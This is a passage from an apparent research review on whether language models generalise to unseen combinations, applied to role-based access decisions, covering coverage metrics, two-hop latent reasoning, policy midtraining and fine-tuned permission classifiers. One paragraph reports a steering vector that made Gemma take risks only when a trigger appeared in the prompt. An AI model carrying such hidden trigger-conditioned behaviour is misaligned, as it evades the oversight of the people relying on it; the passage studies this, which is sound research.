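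However, one experiment in the older paper does not fit the newer account. Ramesh and colleagues combined 25 substitution tables with 25 reorderings, each of which moves the letters to new positions. A direct model trained on 250 of the 625 combinations could handle all 625. Every combination is a different function. Reordering does not change a string of six identical letters, so the outputs for such strings identify the table, and strings of different letters can then be used to identify the reordering. Two combinations may give the same output on a few strings by chance, but this overlap seems far too small to explain the model's success. Pruthi and colleagues' summary, that direct models fail on compositions with a new overall function, is therefore probably too strong.

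Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the two functions combine easily because a table changes which letter appears and a reordering changes where it appears. Neither function needs the other's result. A department match is similar in that its two lookups are independent. This gives some reason for optimism about direct permit-or-deny decisions, although the string task has no step like the final comparison between the two departments.

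### Measuring coverage

Step-by-step models have a different weakness, which Pruthi and colleagues measured as a change in module coverage ("module" is their word for one of the functions). Their measurements use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each item i occurs in test and in training:

D_KL(P_test ‖ P_train) = Σᵢ P_test(i) log(P_test(i) / P_train(i))

The divergence between the test and training proportions is zero if they are the same. If a function fills the first position in one sixth of test sequences but only one sixtieth of training sequences, it adds (1/6) × ln 10, or about 0.38, to the divergence. If that function never fills the first position in training, the divergence is infinite.

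Position-wise coverage shift averages this divergence over the k positions of a sequence:

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

where Tⱼ is the function at position j. Pairwise coverage shift, D_pair, is the same divergence for pairs of neighbouring functions. Pruthi and colleagues made some functions more common at certain positions in training and other functions more common there at test. As D_pos grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Models that represent a position by its absolute place in the text suffered more than models that use relative distance, especially with substitution tables.

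Changing the number of functions had a similar effect. A step-by-step model trained on sequences of six functions did well on sequences with nearly as many functions and much worse on those with only a few, even though identity functions padded every sequence to the same length. So the near-perfect scores of step-by-step models apply to new sequences that have about as many functions as the training sequences, with each function in a position where it appeared in training.

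Missing pairs did less harm. With substitution tables, step-by-step models were robust to changes in neighbouring pairs except in extreme cases where many pairs were absent. Length-two sequences are the closest to a permission test, because every test pair is absent from training. D_pair is infinite there, but the step-by-step models still scored near perfect, so an absent pair is not in itself an obstacle for a model that has learned to write out the steps.

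These results also suggest that a permission study should keep the wording of training and test requests similar. If every training sentence begins with the role and the test asks "Who may read bank statements?", an error may come from the new position of the role's name. The effect of position would be worth testing separately.

### More examples or more combinations

Adding training data can mean more examples of the same combinations or examples of more combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two for image classifiers that had to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. With n values for each property, there are n² combinations. Training included k combinations for each value, and the test images showed the rest.

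With three values per property and two combinations per value, the training data included six of the nine possible combinations. Accuracy was near 100% on these six. On the other three, it fell by 27 to 95% for some properties, depending on the dataset, but by only 3 to 17% for at least one property in each dataset. If anything, these figures understate the drops, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its test accuracy.

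They then gave a network up to four times as many images of the same combinations, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. In this experiment, each value appeared in only one combination, so every red object might be a square and every square red. A network can't learn from such data whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. Part of the failure is therefore like a wrong answer on an undetermined cell, and more images of the same combinations could not have fixed it.

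The experiments that varied the combinations are more informative. Accuracy improved both when each property had more values and when training included more combinations of the same values. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | What the network learned | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| below about 10% | misleading cues | about chance |
| roughly 25–75% | each property separately, but not yet in a regular form | 60–80% |
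| above about 75% | a nearly additive representation | above 90% on most datasets |

In the additive representation, the network's internal vector for a red square is approximately one vector for "red" plus another for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if the sum is exact and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a simple classifier that gets all the others right. However, their networks developed this representation only after training on most of the combinations. Pretrained image models partly had it and did better than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved as training covered more combinations.

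A model with an additive representation need not fail on department policies the way an additive decision rule does, because a later layer can compare the role part with the permission part. The image task requires no such comparison, since both answers are visible in the picture, so success on it is only indirect evidence about a rule that links role and permission.

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) held the amount of data constant and varied only how many tasks it covered. A simulated robot arm had to place one of four objects in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. In one series of policies (the networks that choose the robot's actions), success on held-out tasks was 0.83% after training on four tasks, 23.93% after eight and 82.29% after 16. The error on familiar tasks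 hardly changed.

The choice of tasks mattered as well as their number. With the same number of training tasks, the robot generally did better on held-out tasks whose pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had occurred in training. Wang and colleagues therefore selected 16 tasks that contain every such pair exactly once (an orthogonal design). The resulting policy succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks, compared with 78.6% overall for a policy trained on all 64.

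This is a good result for a quarter of the tasks, but the held-out items were new triples made of familiar pairs. They resemble the earlier case in which the training data show an accountant editing bank statements but not reading them. A simpler version of the robot task is closer to a held-out role-permission pair because it had only an object and a container. In that version, training on about eight of the 16 pairs was nearly as successful as training on all of them.

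In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later step. Wang and colleagues trained on 12 tasks each time and varied how many of the 12 possible pairs of first object and second container those tasks covered. Better coverage raised success and reduced how often both objects went into the same container. A policy that saw only the current part of the instruction could not learn this constraint from any amount of data, because it did not see the second container's name when placing the first object.

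### How the findings fit together

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report that scaling up data and model size alone makes standard neural networks generalise to new combinations, provided that training sufficiently covers the space of tasks. This condition matters when comparing their result with that of Uselis and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. Enlarging a dataset usually adds new combinations as well as repeats, but Uselis and colleagues added only repeats, and did so in the extreme case where each value had a single partner.

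Coverage does not fully explain the results, since direct models failed on substitution tables after seeing 80% of the sequences. They failed because applying one table to the output of another requires the intermediate letter, which a direct model must compute internally for sequences it was not trained on. A step-by-step model avoids this by writing the letter down. The image and robot tasks have no such hidden intermediate result. In the image task the network identifies two properties in parallel, and in the main robot task each part of the instruction controls a different stage.

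So a positive result is least surprising when training covers the pairs that determine the answer and the model can either handle the parts separately or write out intermediate results. It is hardest to get when one part needs the hidden output of another and training included no equivalent combination. Department rules are probably easier than decisions that require the model to find a user's role first.

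Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch. A pretrained language model has already been trained on many examples of comparison and lookup, so it may need fewer combinations. Gemma and Llama still followed the pattern of equivalence, which gives some reason to expect that pretraining weakens the effect without removing it.

### Reinforcement learning and program scaffolds

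In work by He and colleagues, the evidence that separately trained skills do not combine reliably comes mainly from a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning to train it on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one from a search tree. A version trained on single operations improved little or not at all on mixed sequences, while a version trained on sequences improved on both. Earlier, Ramesh and colleagues' small transformers had also failed to combine functions after training only on single ones.

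The contrast was greatest on a task that required the model to work through separate branches and then merge their results. All versions were close to perfect on the single steps, but on the full task, the performance of the version trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

He and colleagues also formalise their explanation, that errors accumulate and intermediate states are unfamiliar, as a bound. If ε is the error rate on single operations, the probability of failing a sequence is at most Cε, where C is larger when single-operation training covers the situations within a sequence less well. For a sequence of T steps, C is normally at least T, so the guarantee weakens as sequences grow. The bound gives no guarantee if a sequence leads to a situation that never occurred in training.

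Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions did well on problems of the training size but degraded sharply on larger ones, where reinforcement learning degraded less. The difference was larger than Fu and Liu usually found outside their length splits. A small test in which the model had to make one or several function calls for a user showed the same advantage for training on combined tasks.

However, these tests mostly used longer versions of familiar mixtures. The version trained on sequences had already seen insertion and deletion together, so its success does not show that reinforcement learning helps with a pair left out of training. He et al. cite a 2025 study by Yuan et al. that comes closer to testing this. It reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to nest string functions.

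Another approach leaves more of the combining to ordinary code. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models inside a harness, a program that manages what the model reads and which tools it can use. In their main design, the model writes code that divides a long text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate language model call and combines the answers. Each call gets a short input of a kind the model already handles well, even if the whole task is new.

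Zhang and colleagues trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model in the harness came much closer to its training performance than the same model without it. It also did best when the subject matter changed, for example from classifying questions to detecting spam. The experiments test new lengths and domains where the method of solution is familiar, and they do not withhold pairs of parts from training.

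A harness could still be useful for permissions. It could query the model for the accountant's department, query it separately for the department that owns bank statements, and compare the two answers in code. The model would never receive the pair "accountant, bank statements" as a single question. Such a system might decide correctly, but the test would measure the model's recall of two facts, since the code applies the rule.

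### Roles with identical rows

Composition equivalence is likely to be common in permission data. A role works like a function that takes a permission and returns "permit" or "deny", and two roles are equivalent if their rows in the matrix are identical. Eight permissions allow 2⁸ = 256 different rows, but the eight roles in the 64-cell example use only four, and every role shares its row with at least one other. Every test item has an equivalent in training, so a model can solve the whole test by copying the equivalent role's decision, much as a direct model reuses an equivalent sequence.

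The held-out pairs in that example require no new behaviour. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as new only if its overall function is new. By that standard, the basic 64-cell test mainly tests whether a model detects identical roles.

Their procedure for finding equivalences has to change before it can work on permissions, because two roles often agree by chance when there are only two possible answers. The accountant and the recruiter share no permissions, yet their rows match in four of eight cells because both are denied everything in the other two departments. A threshold of 1% would put all eight roles into one class. It makes more sense to require identical rows and to list separately the roles that differ in one or two cells.

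The clearance rule introduced earlier can create new behaviour. Suppose the accountant lacks clearance for bank statements, the recruiter lacks clearance for benefit claims, and the other two departments are unchanged. The text states the clearance levels and the rule. Two of the four held-out permits become denials, so the test has two permits and 14 denials.

| Method | Accuracy on all 16 cells | Balanced accuracy | The two changed cells |
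|---|---|---|---|
| Always deny | 87.5% | 50% | both right |
| Copy the most similar role | 87.5% | 92.9% | both wrong |
| Apply both rules | 100% | 100% | both right |

Copying still achieves a balanced accuracy of almost 93%, although it makes a false permit in both cells where similar roles differ. A study should therefore report accuracy separately for the cells that copying gets right and those it gets wrong, much as Pruthi and colleagues reported shared and unshared classes separately. It also needs many such matrices, since each has only two cells that copying gets wrong, and it must keep the unchanged permits in the score so that a model can't succeed by refusing everything.

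Step-by-step training is a natural thing to try on this test. The model would write the role's department and clearance, then the resource's, then the decision. The written steps need to be scored too, because with only two possible decisions, a wrong department or clearance will often lead to the right answer by luck. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models sometimes wrote wrong intermediate strings and still reached the correct final string when the string operations had many equivalences. With substitution tables, the scores for intermediate and final strings were identical.

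## Combining facts learned from separate documents

Large organisations often group rights into tiers and describe them in different places. A staff handbook might state that auditors hold tier-2 rights, and a system manual that tier-2 rights include exporting ledgers. An auditor may therefore export a ledger, although neither document states this. With 50 roles and 200 permissions, 250 statements, each assigning one role or permission to a tier, determine all 10,000 role-permission pairs if each role has exactly the rights of its tier. A model that can't combine the statements would need many of those pairs stated explicitly.

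Researchers call this a two-hop question, because it takes two lookups:

auditor → tier 2 → export ledgers

The middle item, here tier 2, is the bridge. After fine-tuning, neither document is in the prompt, so the model has to recall both facts from its weights. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions this situation, in which an organisation keeps fine-tuning a model on its internal documents to support employees. Using training documents that are absent from the prompt is more broadly called out-of-context reasoning.

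### Facts that models recall but do not join

The closest test of the auditor question is in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), which uses invented married couples and birthplaces. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the model is asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. Because the people are fictional, the answer cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

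There were 693 such triples of person, spouse and city. For 450 of them, the training data contained both single facts, the combined question with a direct answer, and the combined question with written reasoning. For the other 243, it contained only the two single facts. Each item came in 30 wordings, which gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples. The 450 triples serve as examples of how to combine facts, and the model is tested on the combined question for the other 243. In the permission version, the training data would contain worked decisions for other roles and tiers, but only the two separate statements that together imply the auditor's right to export ledgers.

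Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts and did well on questions that combined them when they could write out their reasoning, but they were at chance when they had to name the city immediately. For the two open models, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on cities shuffled between questions. The two losses were almost identical throughout training, so the models gave the correct city no more probability than some other couple's city.

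Llama's direct answers stayed at chance when the researchers removed the examples with written reasoning from the training mixture, and also when they removed every combined question. Removing the reasoning examples also made Llama's answers with reasoning significantly worse. An office that fine-tunes a model on policy statements alone therefore may not get the full benefit of chain of thought afterwards.

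The order of the layers may explain the failure, since the fact about Hay has to be in a later layer than the fact about Russ. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50%, so the chance-level result counts against layer order as the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order anyway by training the first facts into Llama's layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

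They also tried to make the model represent the spouse internally while it read the question. For this they trained on

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

where L_LM is the ordinary language-model loss, c is a small constant, and L_aux measures how badly the vector at the end of the words describing the spouse matches or predicts the spouse's name. On the training questions L_aux reached zero. On new questions it remained poor, and so did the answers. The model had apparently memorised which name to represent for each training question, without learning to look the name up.

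All four models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models without fine-tuning on questions about real people and places, counting only questions for which a model knew both of the facts it had to combine. Direct answers were much worse than answers with reasoning, though the gap may shrink as models grow.

### When direct answers succeeded

Further experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct did find conditions under which it could answer directly.

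| Source of the two facts | Direct answers to the combined question |
|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning documents | chance |
| The same fine-tuning document | above chance |
| The prompt, with the facts of ten other triples | above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | about 20% correct |

The same-document result is the least convincing evidence of composition. If Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, the model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing and skip Hay, as Balesni and colleagues point out. When facts about three other couples separated the two relevant facts, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and with ten other couples it was at chance. Even the result with three is ambiguous, because a model that only remembered which four cities shared a document with Russ could guess among them and be right a quarter of the time. An office could try printing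 each role's tier next to the full list of that tier's rights, but this would come close to training on the role-permission pairs themselves, so they would hardly count as held out.

The success with facts in the prompt is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that Gemini did better with prompting than with fine-tuning. But some models do poorly even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 8 billion weights and 1 trillion training tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and ended with a question about when one of those other people was born. Guessing gets 33.3% right. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that improvement over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500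 tokens of background text. Llama 3 8B is no larger, but Meta trained it on far more text, so the amount of pretraining may explain part of the difference.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that models can compose facts without writing out intermediate steps. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model about attributes of the real thing, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. Its direct answers to the combined questions were correct about 20% of the time, with large differences between topics. No document had connected Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model is very unlikely to have used a shortcut. Still,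 a model that composed the facts whenever it could recall both would have scored around 65%.

This case has limited relevance to permissions. The organisation's own manual defines "Tier 2", so both facts would be new to the model, which is the condition that failed. The exception would be a policy that refers to something widely known, such as a role with "the access that data-protection law gives to a supervisory authority".

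Success on questions about real facts calls for even more caution, because a model may answer correctly without combining the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because that name often appears with hers. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. This would exclude a question that starts with "auditor" and ends with "ledger".

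Fine-tuning can create a similar association. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) examines pretrained models before and after fine-tuning, using prompts that keep the subject and the final relation but drop the middle step. In the marriage example, such a prompt would ask where Russ was born. Across several models, the two-hop answer became more probable on this shortened prompt when the models answered the two-hop question correctly after fine-tuning, but only slightly more probable when they still got it wrong. This looks more like a direct link from subject to answer than two successive lookups. A permission study could test for such a link by training a second copy of the model on documents that put auditors in tier 1. If the model uses the tier to find the answer, its answer about ledgers should change.

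### What the second lookup has to learn

Balesni and colleagues leave open why a fact from pretraining works as the second step when a fact from fine-tuning doesn't. They suggest that a model trained on "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to represent Hay as an output, and that this representation may not work as the input to another lookup. Later work on small transformers supports a similar explanation.

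Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The training data contained every fact, plus 273,600 two-hop combinations built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only individually. Every two-hop test question was new, and the questions varied in whether each step needed a fact from the 95% or the 5%.

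| First fact occurs in training combinations | Second fact occurs in training combinations | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | perfect after long training | 100% |
| no | yes | improves later still | 97% |
| yes | no | near chance | 97% |
| no | no | near chance | 84% |

So the outcome depends on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that when the model trains on a plain fact, such as "tier 2 includes exporting ledgers" in permission terms, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only learn to pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers turn "auditor" into "tier 2", so the upper layers have to do the second lookup, which they never learned for this fact. Measurements fit this explanation. The step from the fifth layer to the output was almost perfectly linear on single facts, as expected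 if the upper layers only pass the answer on, but much less linear on two-hop questions.

The first lookup worked correctly. The researchers took the internal vector for a bridge entity from one fact and inserted it into a question that reaches the same entity by another route. As training continued, the model gave the right answer more often despite the swap, and its accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time.

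This pattern also fits the earlier results, though nobody has shown that it explains them. In the marriage experiment, the facts about the 243 test couples were never combined with other facts during training, which corresponds to the bottom row. A fact such as who created Scala has probably served as the second step of some reasoning in the pretraining text, which corresponds to the second row. If that is right, fine-tuning on a tier's rights should include decisions that use those rights for at least one role. The model would have difficulty applying a right that the manual adds later and that no worked decision uses.

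The looped transformer in the table runs the same layers twice, so the second pass can use the lookups that the first pass learned from plain facts. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a looped model of the same design got 79% right when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination during training, and 66% when neither fact had. An office that fine-tunes an ordinary model can't easily make this change to the architecture, but the result suggests that the standard design had stored the information and had no way to reuse it.

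The loop is not a complete remedy either. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a harder test, in which the bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. They trained models on all the facts from two separate worlds of 500 entities each, but on combinations from only the first, and then tested combinations from the second. A standard transformer, a looped one and a more elaborate looped design each got at most 1.2% right. Zhang and Chen note that a looped model can succeed when trained on many more combinations per fact. They used two per fact in the first world, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 7.2. In office terms, Zhang and Chen's test is like introducing a completely new tier, while the other study's test is like adding a right to a tier that already figures in many decisions.

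They then built a looped model that feeds the bridge into the second pass in the form it would have as an input word, rather like writing "tier 2" down without showing it. When the model was trained to predict only the answers, two of the three versions got nearly everything right. When it was trained to predict every word, as in ordinary training on documents, one of those two failed completely. The other peaked at 78% on average and then declined, finishing between 14% and 86% depending on the random seed. It could still recall both facts during the decline, so testing only the single facts would not have revealed the problem.

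*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports more encouraging results from changing the training method. Its models learn to form intermediate states without writing out a full chain of thought. They came close to chain-of-thought performance on two-hop questions, including a version in which the fine-tuning data supplied the necessary facts. This supports the general picture, since the method explicitly trains the model on the intermediate step.

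### Composition and comparison

The limit on composition goes back to work by Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024), who kept training small transformers long after they had fitted their training data. Generalisation sometimes appears only at that late stage, which is called grokking. According to Zhang and Chen's summary, the models learned to answer new two-hop questions, but only if the bridge had already served as a bridge in training. On comparison questions, however, such as which of two people is older, the models also succeeded with facts that had never been part of a training comparison.

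The permission question could be either a composition or a comparison. The marriage question names Russ and asks for an unknown city, but "May an auditor export a ledger?" names both ends of the chain. If the manual states that exporting ledgers requires tier 2, a model can look up the auditor's tier and the tier required for the export, then compare them. As with a department match, it can probably do both lookups in parallel.

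The wording in the original example makes this harder. "Tier-2 rights include exporting ledgers" names the tier before the right, so a model given the right and asked for the tier would have to recall the sentence backwards. Models trained with plain fine-tuning did very badly at this kind of reversal when Lampinen and colleagues gave them descriptions and asked for names. Two manuals with the same content might therefore give quite different results, depending on whether they list rights under each tier or tiers beside each right. This is a prediction from experiments on other material, but it would be simple to test. A study that used only one wording could easily mistake an effect of sentence order for a failure to compose.

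### Adopting a described behaviour

Despite these failures, there is evidence that models can adopt behaviour they have only seen described in training. Pangolin, a fictional chatbot in *Taken out of context*, answers in German. A model prompted as Pangolin could answer in German without having seen any of Pangolin's replies, though this was rare when training contained only descriptions.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which answers only "yes" or "no", and always wrongly) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). The data described the chatbots' behaviours but gave no examples. The researchers then put sample replies in the conversation, as though the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

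After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but this result is less impressive given that it did so 49% of the time before seeing any replies. It usually failed to infer the names Albatross and Axolotl, and replies full of vowels made it *less* likely to say Axolotl. GPT-4o-mini failed throughout. Both models were better at describing the chatbot's behaviour than at naming it, which makes sense because the behaviour is visible in the conversation, while the name has to be recalled.

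In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained the models in seven stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o that had already learned the descriptions reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words after four stages, while a copy that hadn't learned them needed all seven. GPT-4o-mini again showed no significant difference. Training on descriptions of a behaviour can make it easier to learn from examples later, at least for one behaviour and one model.

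The change inside the model in such cases may be quite simple. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* analyses Gemma 3 12B after LoRA fine-tuning on several tasks, including one that trained the model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one. LoRA added nearly the same direction to the model's internal vectors at each token. On the tasks without a hidden trigger, training a single fixed vector (a steering vector) instead of using LoRA worked as well or better. The paper suggests that the model already has a representation of, say, caution, which many of its circuits use, and that fine-tuning only pushes the model in that direction. These tasks used examples of behaviour for training instead of written descriptions, so applying the explanation to Pangolin is an extrapolation.

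If it does apply, it would help explain why adopting a described trait is easier than combining two rules. The model can already answer in German, and the same push towards German works for every question. In the auditor's case, the right answer may differ between ledgers and payroll, and both answers depend on a tier whose permissions the model has only just learned. A general push towards "permit" would produce the right answer for ledgers but false permits elsewhere.

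The distinction is not absolute, however. In another of the Gemma tasks, the model learned distances between an unnamed "City 12345" and real cities, and could then answer other questions about the unnamed city. Adding a vector at the code name was enough to produce this ability. As in the Scala case, fine-tuning ties a new name to an old concept, and everything the model knows about that concept becomes available. A fixed vector can even produce conditional behaviour. One made Gemma take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, probably by using attention patterns the model already had. But the second fact in the auditor's case doesn't correspond to a concept the model already had.

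### Training on written policies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 train models on long policy documents and examine how they behave in situations that the later training examples do not cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models between pretraining and fine-tuning on synthetic documents that discuss a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The specification discussed can determine how a model generalises from its fine-tuning examples, so two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values.

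*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) confirms the benefit on models from 10 to 100 billion weights, with between 10 million and 1 billion tokens of such documents. The training improved behaviour in areas the fine-tuning examples had not covered. It was less effective when a behaviour was only described, with no direct example in the documents or the fine-tuning data. Cook and colleagues' experiments with programs had a similar result. The artificial worlds above did too, in a sense, since a fact was useful as a second step only after training had used it that way. A follow-up to Li and colleagues' work on Gemini 3 Flash, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, likewise found that fine-tuning on conversations effectively instils traits that hold up in unfamiliar situations.

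These studies deal with values and character, which are closer to the example of Pangolin's German than to that of the auditor's ledger. Operational rules are closer to the ledger example. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) trains Qwen-2.5-32B and Qwen-3-32B on the rules of customer-facing tasks, using between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. When tested without the policy in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-32B did better than an agent with the full policy in its prompt. The evaluation also includes questions about the document and cases in which a new policy overrides the old one, which matters for any office that changes its rules. But the main measure is the share of tasks completed, and a model may complete a task by following clauses one at a time, without combining them, or by repeating workflows from its training examples.

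Results on unseen procedures are similarly hard to interpret. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model learned to conduct debt-collection calls. On a family of procedures left out of training, its pass rate on checks based on the documented procedure rose from 67% before training to 93% afterwards. A model is unlikely to know the details of a procedure it has never read, so the gain presumably comes from following a supplied procedure more closely. *RAISE* (2026), which holds out combinations of access rules, also supplies the requirement with each task.

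For the auditor's question, how companies prepare policy text may matter more than how much of it there is. *SIRF* (2026) describes a system for detecting fraud and other risks that trains about a hundred written policies into a model's weights. For each policy, another language model picks out 6 to 15 key items, such as thresholds and exemptions, explains them, and rewrites the policy in five genres for four audiences. The parts of one policy therefore appear together repeatedly, which should help if models combine facts from the same document more easily. It does not help when a rule in one policy depends on a definition in another, unless someone also writes documents that connect the two and adds decisions that use them.

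## Models fine-tuned to enforce role permissions

Researchers have fine-tuned language models to grant or refuse requests according to the user's role, and the best of these models get about nine in ten decisions right. However, none of the four studies below deliberately withheld specific role-permission pairs from training, so a high score does not show that a model can infer the correct permission for a pair it has not seen. The meaning of each score also depends on where the policy was supplied and what was new at test.

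Almheiri and colleagues trained models on labelled decisions, while Klisura and colleagues gave the model the policy with every request. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write out why a user may or may not receive an answer. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) trained separate LoRA adapters (small matrices added to the model) on separate bodies of data.

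| Study | Where the policy is | What is new at test |
|---|---|---|
| Almheiri and colleagues | in the weights | the wording or the instruction |
| Klisura and colleagues | in the input | the question and the pairing of role and database, or the whole database |
| Li and colleagues | partly in the input, partly in the weights | the question, and probably many pairings of a user with a forbidden document |
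| Jayaraman and colleagues | in a program that selects the adapter | the combination of domains, when adapters are merged |

### Policies learned from labelled decisions

Almheiri and colleagues invented two organisations with 20 roles each. In the flat one, a chief executive is directly above the other 19 roles. The deep one has a chief executive, four department managers and 15 team members. They made two datasets for each organisation. One reused Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers. A clustering program grouped these by similarity and assigned them to roles. For the other dataset, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions and answers to suit each role, such as a marketing associate's question about an advert's click-through rate.

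Each dataset has 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test items. Every instruction has four training examples, two grants and two refusals. The model should grant half of the test requests and refuse the other half, which consists of 300 requests from real roles without the necessary right, 100 from roles that do not exist in the organisation, and 100 from corrupted role names, such as "1..2" for "1.2".

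The input contains the role and the request but no policy, so the model has to rely on what it learned about who may ask what. Almheiri and colleagues compared six small BERT-type classifiers with six language models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the language models with LoRA, either as classifiers that answered "True" or "False" or as generators that wrote the full answer or a refusal. The table gives the range across the six models of each type, averaged over both organisations and three seeds.

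| Dataset | Type of model | Accuracy | False permits | False denials | Non-existent roles refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | BERT classifiers | 74.8–90.0% | 18.3–58.1% | 4.0–6.6% | 90.5–100% |
| Dolly | Language model classifiers | 81.8–88.8% | 20.0–31.0% | 5.2–11.5% | 99.7–100% |
| Dolly | Generators | 73.0–79.7% | 24.0–34.0% | 16.7–23.3% | 97.2–100% |
| Written for roles | BERT classifiers | 65.3–85.6% | 27.9–77.1% | 3.5–7.1% | 99.0–100% |
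| Written for roles | Language model classifiers | 85.2–89.3% | 25.2–34.3% | 2.0–4.3% | 99.7–100% |
| Written for roles | Generators | 74.5–85.3% | 30.0–50.0% | 5.3–14.7% | 75.5–95.8% |

The classifier ModernBERT Large had the highest accuracy on Dolly, at 90.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest on the questions written for roles, at 89.3%. Most models almost always refused requests from non-existent roles. They refused requests from real roles that lacked permission far less often, in 41% to 82% of cases on Dolly and 22% to 75% on the other dataset. Even the two most accurate models granted 18.9% and 25.2% of these requests.

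The headline accuracies also appear to leave out the non-existent and corrupted roles. The false permit rates are almost exactly 100% minus the refusal rate for real roles without the right, and the accuracies fit a test of 800 items, the 500 legitimate requests plus the 300 from those roles. A model that grants everything would score 62.5% on those 800. Over all 1,000 items, the two best models would score about 87% and 85%, mainly because they granted more than half of the requests from corrupted role names. Granting these requests matters less in practice than the other weaknesses, since a login system would normally supply the role in a fixed form.

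Averages over the two organisations greatly understate the classifiers' errors in the deep one. On the questions written for roles, Llama 3.1 8B as a classifier was 97.0% accurate in the flat organisation, with a false permit rate of 3.7%. In the deep organisation, its accuracy was 81.7%, and it granted 46.7% of the requests it should have refused. The other five language model classifiers did about as badly there, with false permit rates between 45% and 51% and false denial rates of about 2%.

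Almheiri and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the deeper hierarchy, but the questions may be partly responsible. In the deep organisation, a manager and the team work on the same subject, so a question that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for the manager could easily resemble one it wrote for a team member. If the wording doesn't show which role the question was written for, the correct decision is undetermined.

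The Dolly labels are even stranger, because nobody could infer them from what each person's job involves. In two examples, the chief executive may ask for the name of the largest train station in Amsterdam and a marketing associate may ask about the fastest train in the world, but the human resources manager may ask neither question. A model can only rely on how similar a new instruction is to those it was trained on, so a score of 90% here mostly reflects how well it has learned the clusters.

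The models did best when one part of the request was enough to decide whether to answer. For example, if the role doesn't exist, the question doesn't affect the decision. In a further experiment, Almheiri and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to refuse certain topics, such as weapons or politics, for every role, and it then refused 99% to 100% of new questions on those topics. The errors were concentrated in requests where the model had to consider the role and the instruction together, as a permission matrix requires.

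### Moving up the hierarchy

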